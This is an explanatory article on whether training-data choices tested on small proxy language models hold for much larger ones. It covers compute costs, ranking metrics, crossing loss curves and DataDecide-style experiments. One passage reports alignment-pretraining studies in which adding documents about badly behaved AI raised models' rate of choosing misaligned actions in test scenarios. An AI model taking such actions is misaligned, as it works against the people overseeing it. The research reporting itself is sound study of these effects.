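# When small-model findings about training data reverse in large models

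## Small proxy models and the conclusions drawn from them

Much of what a large language model can do, and how it behaves, depends on the text it is trained on. Developers have to choose that text before they pay for the full training run, so they usually train much smaller models on the candidate datasets and see which does best. The small models are called proxy models, and the large model they stand in for is called the target model. Data teams at the leading AI companies use proxy models routinely, according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Safety researchers also use them to test whether a change to the training data makes a model safer. This approach is sound only if what holds in the small model also holds in the large one. Sometimes the effect shrinks as models grow, and sometimes it reverses, so that data that helped the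 small model harms the large one.

### How training works

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, of which there can be millions to trillions. Its text is split into tokens, which are typically short words or parts of longer ones. During training, the model gets a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes it as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of text.

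The standard measure of success is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the true token one chance in ten would have a loss of about 2.30, and at one chance in eight the loss would be about 2.08. Some developers instead report perplexity, which is the same quantity before taking the logarithm (10 and 8 in these two cases). Validation loss is measured on text that the model did not train on, so that memorising the training data does not count as success. The loss also depends on which text is used. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on one fixed dataset from OpenAI's own codebase, and the same models might rank in a different order on a set of encyclopaedia articles.

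Training happens in stages. Pretraining, the main run on general text, produces a model that predicts text. Midtraining is shorter and uses more carefully selected text, often mathematics, code or long documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that models learn in this stage to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Pretraining loss does not depend on what the model learns in post-training.

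### What developers can change in the data

A data intervention is any deliberate change to what a model trains on. The most studied kind changes the data mixture, which is the share of the training text that comes from each source. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) represents the mixture as a list of weights, one per source, that add up to 1. The best mixture is the one that gives the trained model the lowest validation loss. Searching for it directly requires training a new model for each mixture tested.

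Simple rules such as temperature sampling avoid the search. Temperature sampling raises each source's natural share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two sources at 90 and 10 per cent, setting T to 2 moves them to 75 and 25 per cent. The smaller source is then sampled two and a half times as often, and if it is small enough, its documents will start to repeat during training. Repetition is thus partly a by-product of the mixture, though developers can also control it directly. UniMax, one of the methods in Chen and colleagues' survey, caps the number of times any source may repeat.

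Developers also choose whether to keep one data mixture for the whole run or change it during training. For the multilingual model mmBERT, the sampling temperature T rose in steps from 1.43 to 3.33, which gave rarer languages a growing share of the data towards the end.

Filtering removes individual documents rather than whole sources. It can remove spam, near-duplicates or pages that score badly on a quality test, and a safety team might use it to remove text about making biological weapons. Developers can also add documents that the corpus would otherwise lack, such as model-written articles that describe AI systems behaving well. A data recipe is one complete set of these choices, covering sources, filtering, deduplication and proportions.

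### The cost of a full-scale test

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A short rule gives it closely enough for most purposes:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict a token, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to correct the parameters. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token. In sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹, or 6 × 10²⁰, operations.

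Most public comparisons of data recipes stop at about 1 billion parameters, and very few pass 10 billion. The largest models in DataDecide, a public suite for testing how often experiments on small models lead to the right choice of data, also have about 1 billion. Wang and colleagues tested 23 recipes on models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. In one of their main comparisons, the proxy had 125 million parameters and the target, the "large" model of the experiment, had 1 billion.

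Frontier runs, the ones that produce the most capable models, are far larger. The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 830,000 times the worked example. The estimate is rough, since Epoch AI inferred Grok 4's chip time from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, as Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, and most leading models of the past year have no estimate. But even if the Grok 4 figure were 30 times too high, the run would still be about 28,000 times the size of the worked example.

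Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training. A run of exactly 10²⁶ operations would use about 170,000 times as many operations as the worked example.

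In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained several hundred models to find which split of a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss. They arrived at about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the compute-optimal ratio. Their large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At this ratio, the rule above gives 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations for a model with N parameters, so a model with 1,000 times as many parameters takes a million times as much compute. A run of 10²⁶ operations at this ratio would train about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens.

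The ratio is only a reference point. Developers often train on more text than it suggests, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. The worked example has 100 tokens per parameter, five times the ratio. Sparse models may have a different optimum. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter for one such design, though the details of these models are secret.

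Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million H100-hours (an H100 is a widely used AI chip). Trying all 23 of Wang and colleagues' recipes at that scale would cost about $11 billion. It would also take too long. Frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, and are heading for a practical limit of around nine months. The gap between proxies and frontier models is unlikely to close by itself, because the compute used in frontier runs has been growing about fivefold a year, on Epoch AI's figures, and a proxy of fixed size falls behind at the same rate.

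Experiments are still not a minor expense. Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean only the final run, and it estimates OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Some companies' internal experiments may well be much larger than the public ones, but outsiders mostly cannot tell because companies tend to keep such figures from competitors.

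### The argument from small to large

Suppose a team trains two models of 1 billion parameters, one on ordinary web text and one on the same text after a stricter quality filter. The second ends with the lower validation loss, and the team decides to use the filter for a model several hundred times larger. Chen and colleagues name the assumption behind many methods of this type: the ranking of data mixtures stays largely the same between the proxy and the main model. In symbols, for two recipes A and B,

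$$\operatorname{sign}\big(L_{\text{small}}(A) - L_{\text{small}}(B)\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(L_{\text{large}}(A) - L_{\text{large}}(B)\big)$$

where L is the validation loss after training. This is compact, but it packs several assumptions into one line, and it stops at validation loss, which is seldom what anyone finally wants. Taken apart, the inference has five premises:

1. The difference seen in the small model is real and not chance.
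2. It does not depend on incidental settings of the experiment.
3. Nothing that changes with size changes its sign.
4. What was measured stands for what is wanted in the large model.
5. Later training leaves the effect in place.

Therefore the intervention will help the large model.

The first premise is that the filter's advantage is larger than the random variation between training runs. Two runs on an identical recipe end with slightly different losses because training starts from random parameter values and takes the documents in a random order. An advantage within that variation could be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that the filter would help at another model size.

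Incidental settings are choices that every training run requires but that don't concern the data, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters, and the batch size, which sets how much text goes into each correction. Wang and colleagues describe a data team that compares recipes with these settings fixed, then passes the winner to a model-training team, which tunes the settings for that dataset. The large run therefore differs from the small experiment in its settings as well as its size. Under premise 2, the change in settings does not affect which recipe wins.

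Premise 3 concerns the differences that come with a larger model. A larger model can store more information from its training data and may have abilities that the small one lacks. If the developer holds the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, it also trains on far more text, which can change what a recipe amounts to in practice. Suppose a source of 10 billion tokens has a 1 per cent share of the mixture. A proxy with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, sees a fiftieth of that source once. A target trained on 18 trillion tokens sees the whole source 18 times, so it has much more opportunity to memorise it, even though the source's share is the same in both runs. Premise 3 is that such differences may change the size of a recipe's effect but do not turn a benefit into a harm.

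The fourth premise is that if one recipe does better than another on the chosen measure, it also does better on whatever the team cares about. The team in the example measured loss on held-out text, while its company may want a model that repairs software. A safety team may have measured how a small model answers multiple-choice questions about deception, when its concern is what a far more capable model does in the middle of a long task. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but the fourth premise is a further claim about how two recipes compare.

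Finally, later training stages can change the effect of an intervention. Midtraining or post-training could strengthen, erase or reverse the effect of a pretraining filter before users see the model. Earlier data can also affect later training, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a mixture with too much narrow or biased material may make later safety training harder. An experiment that ends with pretraining measures none of this, so premise 5 needs other evidence.

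The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. If each held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59 per cent of the time. The conclusion can still be true when a premise fails, since two errors may cancel, but then the small experiment was not a good reason to believe it.

A capability team relies on this argument because it has to settle the training recipe before spending an enormous amount on the full run. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". A safety team relies on it because measuring an intervention's effect takes at least two models that differ only in that intervention, and a second frontier run just for comparison would cost about as much as the first.

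## What counts as transfer, fading and reversal

Premise 3 of the argument above lets the effect of a data intervention change in size as models grow, but not in sign. Testing that requires an exact definition of the effect. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, adapt one from causal inference in the social sciences: the expected outcome with a change minus the expected outcome without it, for one particular training setup. For models of size N,

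$$\Delta(N) = \mathbb{E}[\text{performance with the intervention}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{performance without it}]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over training runs that differ only by chance. A positive effect means better performance, so if the measure is loss, a fall in loss counts as positive.

The definition still doesn't specify what else changes with N. A larger model usually gets more text and a different learning rate, and König and colleagues call the rules for these changes a scaling recipe. For data interventions, the rule for how much data to add matters a great deal. Suppose a team adds 100 million tokens of special documents to a proxy's 20 billion training tokens, or 0.5 per cent of the total. In a target run of 18 trillion tokens, the same documents would make up less than 0.001 per cent, and keeping the share at 0.5 per cent would take 90 billion tokens. Two teams could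 find different effects for what both call the same intervention if one keeps the number of added tokens fixed and the other keeps the share fixed.

### The possible outcomes

Suppose an intervention raises a proxy's accuracy on some test by 4 percentage points. If the target model also gains about 4 points, the effect has transferred. If the target gains 1 point and still larger models gain even less, the effect is fading. If the target loses 3 points, the effect has reversed. A crossover is a scale at which Δ(N) crosses zero, so if the effect varies smoothly with scale, a reversal implies at least one crossover between the two sizes. There is no agreed threshold between transfer and fading, and the distinction often makes no practical difference, since a filter that gains 1 point may still be worth using. The sign of the effect matters more, because a negative effect changes the right decision.

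Medical statisticians make a similar distinction for treatments that work differently in different groups of patients. In a quantitative interaction, the size of the benefit varies. In a qualitative interaction, treatment A is better for some groups and treatment B for others. *Quint*, a paper on software for finding such groups, also calls this a disordinal interaction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* defines qualitative interactions more broadly, including cases where a treatment is merely ineffective in one group. For training data, it is better to separate fading from reversal, because an intervention that fades to nothing wastes some effort, while one that reverses makes the large model worse than if the team had left the data alone.

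Two other outcomes are easy to confuse with these. First, an effect may appear only above some model size. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short reflections on values to pretraining documents. On one set of moral dilemmas, the gain over ordinary training was about 2 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 18 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model also trained on five times as many tokens, so parameters alone may not explain the difference. König and colleagues point out that a proxy model below the threshold cannot reveal an emergent behaviour. Second, the way small models are scored may hide a difference between datasets. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) found that small models' accuracy on two coding tests was nearly useless for choosing data, but the probability they gave to the correct answer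 was informative.

The other outcome is a shift in the best setting. In this invented example, a team varies the share of code in the training text and records the loss:

| Share of code | Loss, small model | Loss, large model |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| 10% | 2.90 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 2.93 | 2.30 |

Code helps at both sizes, so its effect has not reversed, but the ranking of the 10 and 20 per cent shares has. A team that uses the small model's best share for the large model ends up with a loss 0.03 higher than necessary. Any claim of reversal has to name both recipes it compares.

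### Scoring a proxy over many recipes

With many candidate recipes, researchers need a summary of how well the proxy's results match the target's. Magnusson and colleagues use decision accuracy, the share of pairs for which the proxy picks the recipe that wins in the target:

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{I}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat y_A-\hat y_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big]$$

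Here 𝒫 is the set of all pairs, ŷ is the performance the proxy predicts, y is the performance in the target, and 𝕀 is 1 if the signs agree and 0 otherwise. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. If there are no ties, doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives Kendall's τ, an older measure of agreement between rankings.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the distance between each recipe's two ranks, so a recipe that moves five places counts for much more than one that moves a single place. For n recipes without ties, with dᵢ the difference between the two ranks of recipe i,

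$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. *RegMix* (2024), which proposes a method for choosing data mixtures, uses it to test its "rank invariance hypothesis" that mixtures keep their relative order as models and token counts grow. The correlations were high in a test of 64 mixtures on models with 1 million to 1 billion parameters.

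Regret is the performance lost by following the proxy. Wang and colleagues use a version for teams that can afford to try the proxy's k favourite recipes at full scale:

$$\text{regret}_k = \max_i y_i - \max_{i\in T_k} y_i$$

where T_k is the set of those k recipes. They measure every y after tuning the target model's settings for that recipe. With k = 1, the team simply uses the proxy's first choice.

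These measures can disagree badly. Here are six invented recipes and two invented proxies:

| Recipe | Accuracy in target | Rank in target | Rank in proxy P | Rank in proxy Q |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1 | 60.0% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| R2 | 55.0% | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| R3 | 54.9% | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| R4 | 54.8% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| R5 | 54.7% | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| R6 | 54.6% | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Proxy P gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, a decision accuracy of 93 per cent, and its rank correlation is 0.94. Its one mistake is to swap the top two recipes, so a team that picks P's top recipe loses 5 points. Proxy Q gets only 5 pairs right, and its rank correlation is −0.14, but it ranks R1 first, so a team that picks Q's top recipe loses nothing. Q's ten wrong pairs are all among recipes within 0.4 points of each other, where the target's own order could easily be chance. A team that can run two recipes at full scale could also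 use P safely, since R1 is among P's top two.

Regret is the most direct measure for choosing a recipe, but computing it requires a full-scale run of every candidate. Rankings are also of little use to a safety team, which usually has one intervention and one comparison model. With only one pair to compare, the team needs the sign and size of Δ(N).

### Two recipes that cross

Loss tends to fall with compute along a smooth curve, which Magnusson and colleagues write as

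$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E$$

E is a floor that more compute does not lower, A sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and α, the exponent, sets how fast it falls. Different datasets can have different constants. Take two invented recipes, with x as compute relative to the proxy run:

$$L_A = 2 + 1.00\,x^{-0.10} \qquad\qquad L_B = 2 + 1.05\,x^{-0.12}$$

| Compute, x | Loss with A | Loss with B | Leader |
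|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.01 | 3.585 | 3.825 | A by 0.240 |
| 0.1 | 3.259 | 3.384 | A by 0.125 |
| 1 (proxy) | 3.000 | 3.050 | A by 0.050 |
| 10 | 2.794 | 2.797 | A by 0.002 |
| 100 | 2.631 | 2.604 | B by 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 2.501 | 2.458 | B by 0.043 |

The curves cross where x^0.02 = 1.05, so at x = 1.05^50, or about 11.5. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. If the proxy has 1 billion parameters, B therefore overtakes A at about 3.4 billion. If B's exponent is 0.11, the gap between the exponents is 0.01 and the crossing moves to x = 1.05^100, about 130, or 11.5 billion parameters. If B's exponent is 0.10 or less, B never overtakes A.

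The proxy results are identical in all of these cases, 3.00 against 3.05, because x^−α equals 1 at x = 1 for any α. A ranking at one scale contains no information about slopes. Repeating the proxy runs with new random seeds would make the team more certain that A leads at that scale, but it would not help them predict the ranking at the target scale.

Smaller runs would help the team see A's lead shrinking. Runs at a hundredth and a tenth of the proxy's compute would together add 11 per cent to the compute used, and would show leads of 0.240 and 0.125. Predicting where the lead will vanish is harder, because an error of 0.02 in the measured loss can move the predicted crossing by a factor of two or three. If the true gap at x = 1 were 0.03 rather than 0.05, the crossing would be at x = 4.4, and with a gap of 0.07 it would be at 29. Magnusson and colleagues observed frequent crossings among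 their 25 recipes, in models of up to 1 billion parameters, but found it difficult to tell real ones from noise. Ranking recipes at a single size still worked fairly well for them, which suggests that most of the crossings did not matter much over that range, but a target thousands of times larger leaves far more room for crossings.

The two curves also show that whether an advantage fades depends on the unit of measurement. B's lead in loss peaks at 0.052 near x = 100,000 and falls to 0.043 by x = 100 million, because both curves are approaching the same floor. But to match B, A would need 6 times as much compute at the first point and 24 times as much at the second, so B's advantage grows when measured in compute. B is ahead in both units, which is one more reason to treat reversal as a firmer category than fading.

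### Hard cases

Some published results look like reversals but involve no change in model size. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave one extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, which made up about 1 per cent of its training text. They had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in short scenarios. Before post-training, the extra documents raised the rate of misaligned choices from 44.7 to 50.8 per cent on the questions closest to those documents. After identical post-training, the model with the extra documents had the lower rate, 26.9 per cent against 34.9.

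The sign changed between training stages, so this is a failure of premise 5, not a reversal with scale. It also isn't a general rule about such documents. When Tice and colleagues added them only near the end of base training, the rate after post-training was about 45 per cent, well above 34.9. They trained each model only once, and their error bars cover different wordings of the prompt, so chance differences between runs may explain some of the pattern. Still, a team that tested its proxy before post-training and its target afterwards could easily mistake such a change for an effect of size. A change in settings can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that slightly raising the learning rate reversed the ranking of two recipes in a model of 125 million parameters.

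A weaker result is also hard to interpret when several things have changed at once. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI retried Tice and colleagues' idea on a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model whose parameter count is not public. OpenAI trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI systems and another on documents about badly behaved ones, with no other text mixed in. Post-training consisted of reasoning tasks without safety data, and the models reasoned before answering. The effect on Tice and colleagues' own questions was in the same direction but smaller. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the average scores of the two copies and an untreated model did not differ significantly.

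According to *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023), a finding may fail to carry over to other populations, treatments, outcomes or contexts. OpenAI's retry changed all four, if models count as the population. The retry is good evidence that the original result does not hold everywhere, and a company with a similar pipeline should take it seriously. But it cannot show that model size was responsible, so even "fading" is too strong a label if it means fading with scale. To show that size was responsible, someone would have to put a smaller model through the same pipeline and find the larger effect there.

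Selection can also make a lead appear to fade. The winner among 23 recipes probably owes part of its lead to luck, so the lead will tend to shrink in any retest, even one at the same model size. A team should repeat the small comparison with fresh seeds before attributing the fading to scale.

A non-significant result in a large model does not establish a reversal, or even fading. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe could reach 2 percentage points of accuracy at 1 billion parameters. With that much noise and one run per recipe, the 95 per cent interval around a measured difference is about 5.5 points either way, and a true gain of 4 points would miss significance about seven times in ten. Suppose the proxy gained 4 points and the target measured a loss of 1. The target's interval would run from −6.5 to +4.5, which is compatible with transfer,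 fading and reversal. Narrowing it to 1.5 points either way would rule out full transfer, but would take about 14 runs of each recipe. A reversal requires the whole interval to lie below zero, so with one run per recipe at this noise level, the target would have to show a loss of more than 5.5 points.

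## How often small models pick the right data

Developers rarely find out whether a small proxy model led them to the right data, because they train a large model only on the recipe they chose. For DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues trained the larger models on every recipe, so they could count how often the small models had led to the right choice.

### The DataDecide experiment

The suite contains 1,050 models, made from 25 data recipes at 14 sizes with 3 random seeds each. The sizes range from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. A full run uses 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest models train on 100 billion tokens. At 1 billion parameters, all three runs of each recipe finished, but at smaller sizes the second and third stopped early to save compute.

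The recipes are ordinary web corpora and variations on them. Five are versions of a corpus called Dolma 1.7, and four of those leave something out, such as code or Reddit posts. Three blend Dolma with another corpus, DCLM-Baseline, in different proportions. Most of the rest differ from another recipe only in the quality filter.

Magnusson and colleagues scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge, elementary science and common sense. A model gets a question right if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option. The true winner of a pair is the recipe whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher accuracy, averaged over all ten tests and all three seeds.

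Ranking the 25 recipes by their scores at 150 million parameters correctly predicts which of two recipes will do better at the target size for about 80 per cent of pairs. About 60 of the 300 pairs therefore come out in the wrong order. A proxy model of that size takes about a forty-fourth of the target model's compute. Decision accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, rises roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's compute, so each tenfold increase in compute brings about the same improvement.

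The 60 errors are not all reversals. Some are failures of premise 1, that the difference in the small model is real and not chance. A simple model gives an idea of how many chance could produce. If scores follow a bell curve, decision accuracy depends only on the correlation r between the proxy's scores and the target's:

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 80 per cent corresponds to r = 0.81. Now suppose that every recipe has exactly the same true advantage at both sizes, so that there are no reversals at all. Let q be the standard deviation between runs of one recipe divided by the standard deviation between recipes. With one small run per recipe and the average of three large ones,

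$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+q^2}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+q^2/3}}$$

and q = 0.6 gives r = 0.81. Noise a little over half as large as the differences between recipes would therefore be enough to explain every error. The real ratio varies from test to test, and the number of real reversals among the 60 is unknown.

### Why some tests predict better than others

On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, proxies with 100,000 times less compute than the target give useful rankings of training datasets. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short passage, requires far larger proxies. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a text, the rankings are close to useless until the proxy is a half-trained copy of the target.

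Magnusson and colleagues trace these differences partly to the noise between seeds and the spread between recipes. Scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, vary little between seeds, while scores on ARC Easy vary widely between recipes. Some tests hardly separate datasets. Among the 1-billion-parameter models that *RegMix* trained on 64 mixtures, the best beat the worst by 14.6 points at predicting the last word of a passage, but by only 1.5 points on questions about social situations. With seed noise of up to 2 points, as in DataDecide, even a second full-size run could not rank 64 models whose scores span only 1.5 points.

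Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve through results from several model sizes, and none made better decisions than ranking at a single size for the same total compute. Most of these methods first predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, using between 3 and 14 model sizes. In principle, such a fit can predict a crossing that a single proxy size can't reveal, like the one between the invented curves in the previous section. The most likely reason it didn't help is that, as with those curves, small errors move the predicted crossing too far.

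Scoring the proxy by the probability it assigns to the right answer, instead of by plain accuracy, helped much more. With this measure, decision accuracy passes 80 per cent on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the two coding tests with only 0.01 per cent of the target's compute, or a proxy of about 10 million parameters. On two mathematics tests, however, the proxies stayed near chance with either measure. Once a proxy has more than about a tenth of the target's compute, plain accuracy tends to become the better guide.

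Two later teams improved on this with the same 25 recipes. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) had a frontier model write out its reasoning for each question. They then measured the proxy's loss on that text, giving more weight to tokens to which the frontier model had assigned high probability. Their proxies had 3.7 to 98 million parameters and got up to 80.8 per cent of pairs right for a target model with 1.2 billion parameters, on two tests. The older measures needed 100 to 733 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

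Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, picked the right data more than 85 per cent of the time with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Their best measure is how often the tokens of a worked solution are among the proxy's top five predictions, with common tokens given more weight. The proxy only has to predict each token of a solution it is given, which a model of 4 million parameters can do to some extent long before it can solve any problems itself.

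The 85 per cent is probably a little high, because Patel and colleagues picked this measure from 80 candidates after seeing how they all did. Another of their experiments, which ranked 18 finished models, shows how much such picking can inflate a result. The best single measure had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the models' true performance when they chose it using all the results, and 0.54 when they chose it on some tests and applied it to others. Even a similarly reduced figure would be striking, because if a model of 4 million parameters predicts most of the ordering at 1 billion, these recipes must have broadly similar effects over a 250-fold range of sizes.

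### How small a proxy can be

All of that evidence comes from one set of models. In a separate set of experiments, *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) trained models on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four picked by selection algorithms, and compared their losses on six kinds of test text. The large target model had 760 million parameters. A 57-million-parameter proxy used 175 times less compute, and its losses generally tracked the target's closely as the dataset changed. With a 40-million-parameter proxy and 370 times less compute, the match broke down on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, but held on the other four kinds of text. A proxy's losses on a test could still be informative when it did no better than guessing on that test.

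*RegMix* trains 512 tiny models on random mixtures of 17 sources, fits a regression that predicts loss from the mixture, and uses it to find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. This method relies on the rank invariance hypothesis, which holds that the ranking of mixtures stays the same across model sizes. The regression was fitted to models described as having 1 million parameters, and its ranking of 64 unseen mixtures had a correlation of 0.97 with their actual ranking at 1 billion parameters. A model trained on the recommended mixture had a lower loss than models trained on any of the 64.

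This was a fairly easy version of the problem, because the outcome was loss on web-crawl text and the share of web-crawl text in the 64 mixtures ranged from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent. A proxy doesn't need to be very good to detect a difference that large. However, the method still beat the alternatives when the researchers removed all web-crawl text from training, so differences in the share of web-crawl text don't fully explain the result.

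*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) tested proxies of several sizes on finer distinctions. It split one web corpus into 24 topics, varied their shares, and compared the proxies with 1-billion-parameter targets on 52 tasks. The rank correlation was 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters and about 0.89 for those with 15 million or more. *Olmix* also found that the public implementation of the "1M" model in *RegMix* has closer to 15 million parameters, so the lower correlation at 1 million does not contradict the *RegMix* results.

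The same confusion affects *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The team ranked 55 mixtures with proxies of 70 to 510 million parameters and compared the rankings with those from a 510-million-parameter target. Every proxy size did well when mixtures were ranked by loss on one web source. A harder test required a proxy to order a pair of mixtures correctly on three averages at once: loss on the training sources, loss on question-answering tasks, and loss on both together. The 70-million models were much worse at this, so the team used 280-million models to choose mixtures for its 1-billion models. But these sizes include the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. Without it, the "70M" model has 2.6 million parameters and the "280M" model has 85 million. The proxies that failed in these two experiments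 therefore had at most a few million parameters outside the embedding.

The bell-curve formula also puts rank correlations and decision accuracy on one scale. A Spearman correlation ρ corresponds to r = 2 sin(πρ/6). The figures for *RegMix* and *Olmix* below are converted this way.

| Source | Proxy | Target | Target's compute ÷ proxy's | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Magnusson and colleagues | 150M | 1B | 44 | 80% |
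| Koh and colleagues | up to 98M | 1.2B | 150 or more | up to 81% |
| Patel and colleagues | 4M | 1B | about 100,000 | over 85% |
| *RegMix* | "1M" | 1B | 25,000, or 1,700 if really 15M | about 93% |
| *Olmix* | 1M | 1B | 1,000,000 | about 77% |
| *Olmix* | 30M | 1B | 1,100 | about 86% |

The table shows that the 80 per cent figure does not hold in every setting, but it does not show which method is best, because the rows differ in recipes and outcomes. The proxy's learning rate can also change these figures, as Wang and colleagues found with their 23 recipes.

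### Ranking datasets and designing them

A proxy that ranks whole datasets well can still be poor at choosing the documents to build one. Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to estimate how much each training document helps on a task, then trained the 760-million-parameter model on the documents with the best estimates. Every proxy they tried, down to 125 million parameters, beat random selection by a wide margin. But the results began to worsen once the proxy had a quarter of the larger model's compute, which means about half its size at their fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. When they ranked ten datasets, a 175-fold gap in compute had mostly done no harm.

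Searching hard for the best mixture causes a related problem. Chen, Murray and colleagues compared ways of choosing a final data mixture using proxies with 30 million parameters, and the mixture with the lowest predicted loss did not produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. They got a better model by adding a penalty for moving far from the data's natural proportions, even though the resulting mixture had a higher predicted loss. An exact search minimizes predicted loss partly by exploiting errors in the prediction, and the penalty limits how much it can do this.

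The choice of outcome matters at least as much. Belenki and colleagues optimised one mixture for average loss on the training sources, and the 1-billion-parameter model trained on it had the lowest such loss of any they compared. On ten downstream tests, that model scored 35.2 per cent, worse than the 37.0 per cent from sampling each source in proportion to its size. A mixture that also accounted for loss on question-answering tasks scored 38.3 per cent. Among their 510-million-parameter models, mixtures with lower loss on GitHub code tended to do slightly worse on the tests. The proxies had transferred well, but premise 4, that the measure stands for what the team wants, had failed.

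### Tests above 1 billion parameters

DataDecide took about 820,000 H100-hours. Making every model ten times larger at the same ratio of tokens to parameters would multiply the compute by 100, to about 82 million H100-hours, a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. This is why larger tests compare only a handful of recipes or take some shortcut.

*RegMix* includes a test on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The mixture chosen using the tiny proxies beat a human-chosen one by 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.2 points at 1 billion parameters on nearly the same tests. This is good evidence of transfer for one pair of mixtures. The ranking reversed on QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The proxy-chosen mixture led by about 6 points at 1 billion parameters and trailed by about 3 at 7 billion, but all four scores were within 9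 points of random guessing, so the reversal may well be noise. Using 1-billion-parameter proxies did not produce a better mixture for the 7-billion model than using the tiny ones, although there were only 128 of the larger proxies and 512 of the tiny ones.

For supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests seven data recipes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one. At least 17 of the 21 pairs of recipes ranked in the same order in both models. The top two recipes swapped places, but only 0.02 points separated them in the larger model. In a larger reversal, one recipe led another by 2.8 points in the small model and trailed it by 2.5 in the large one.

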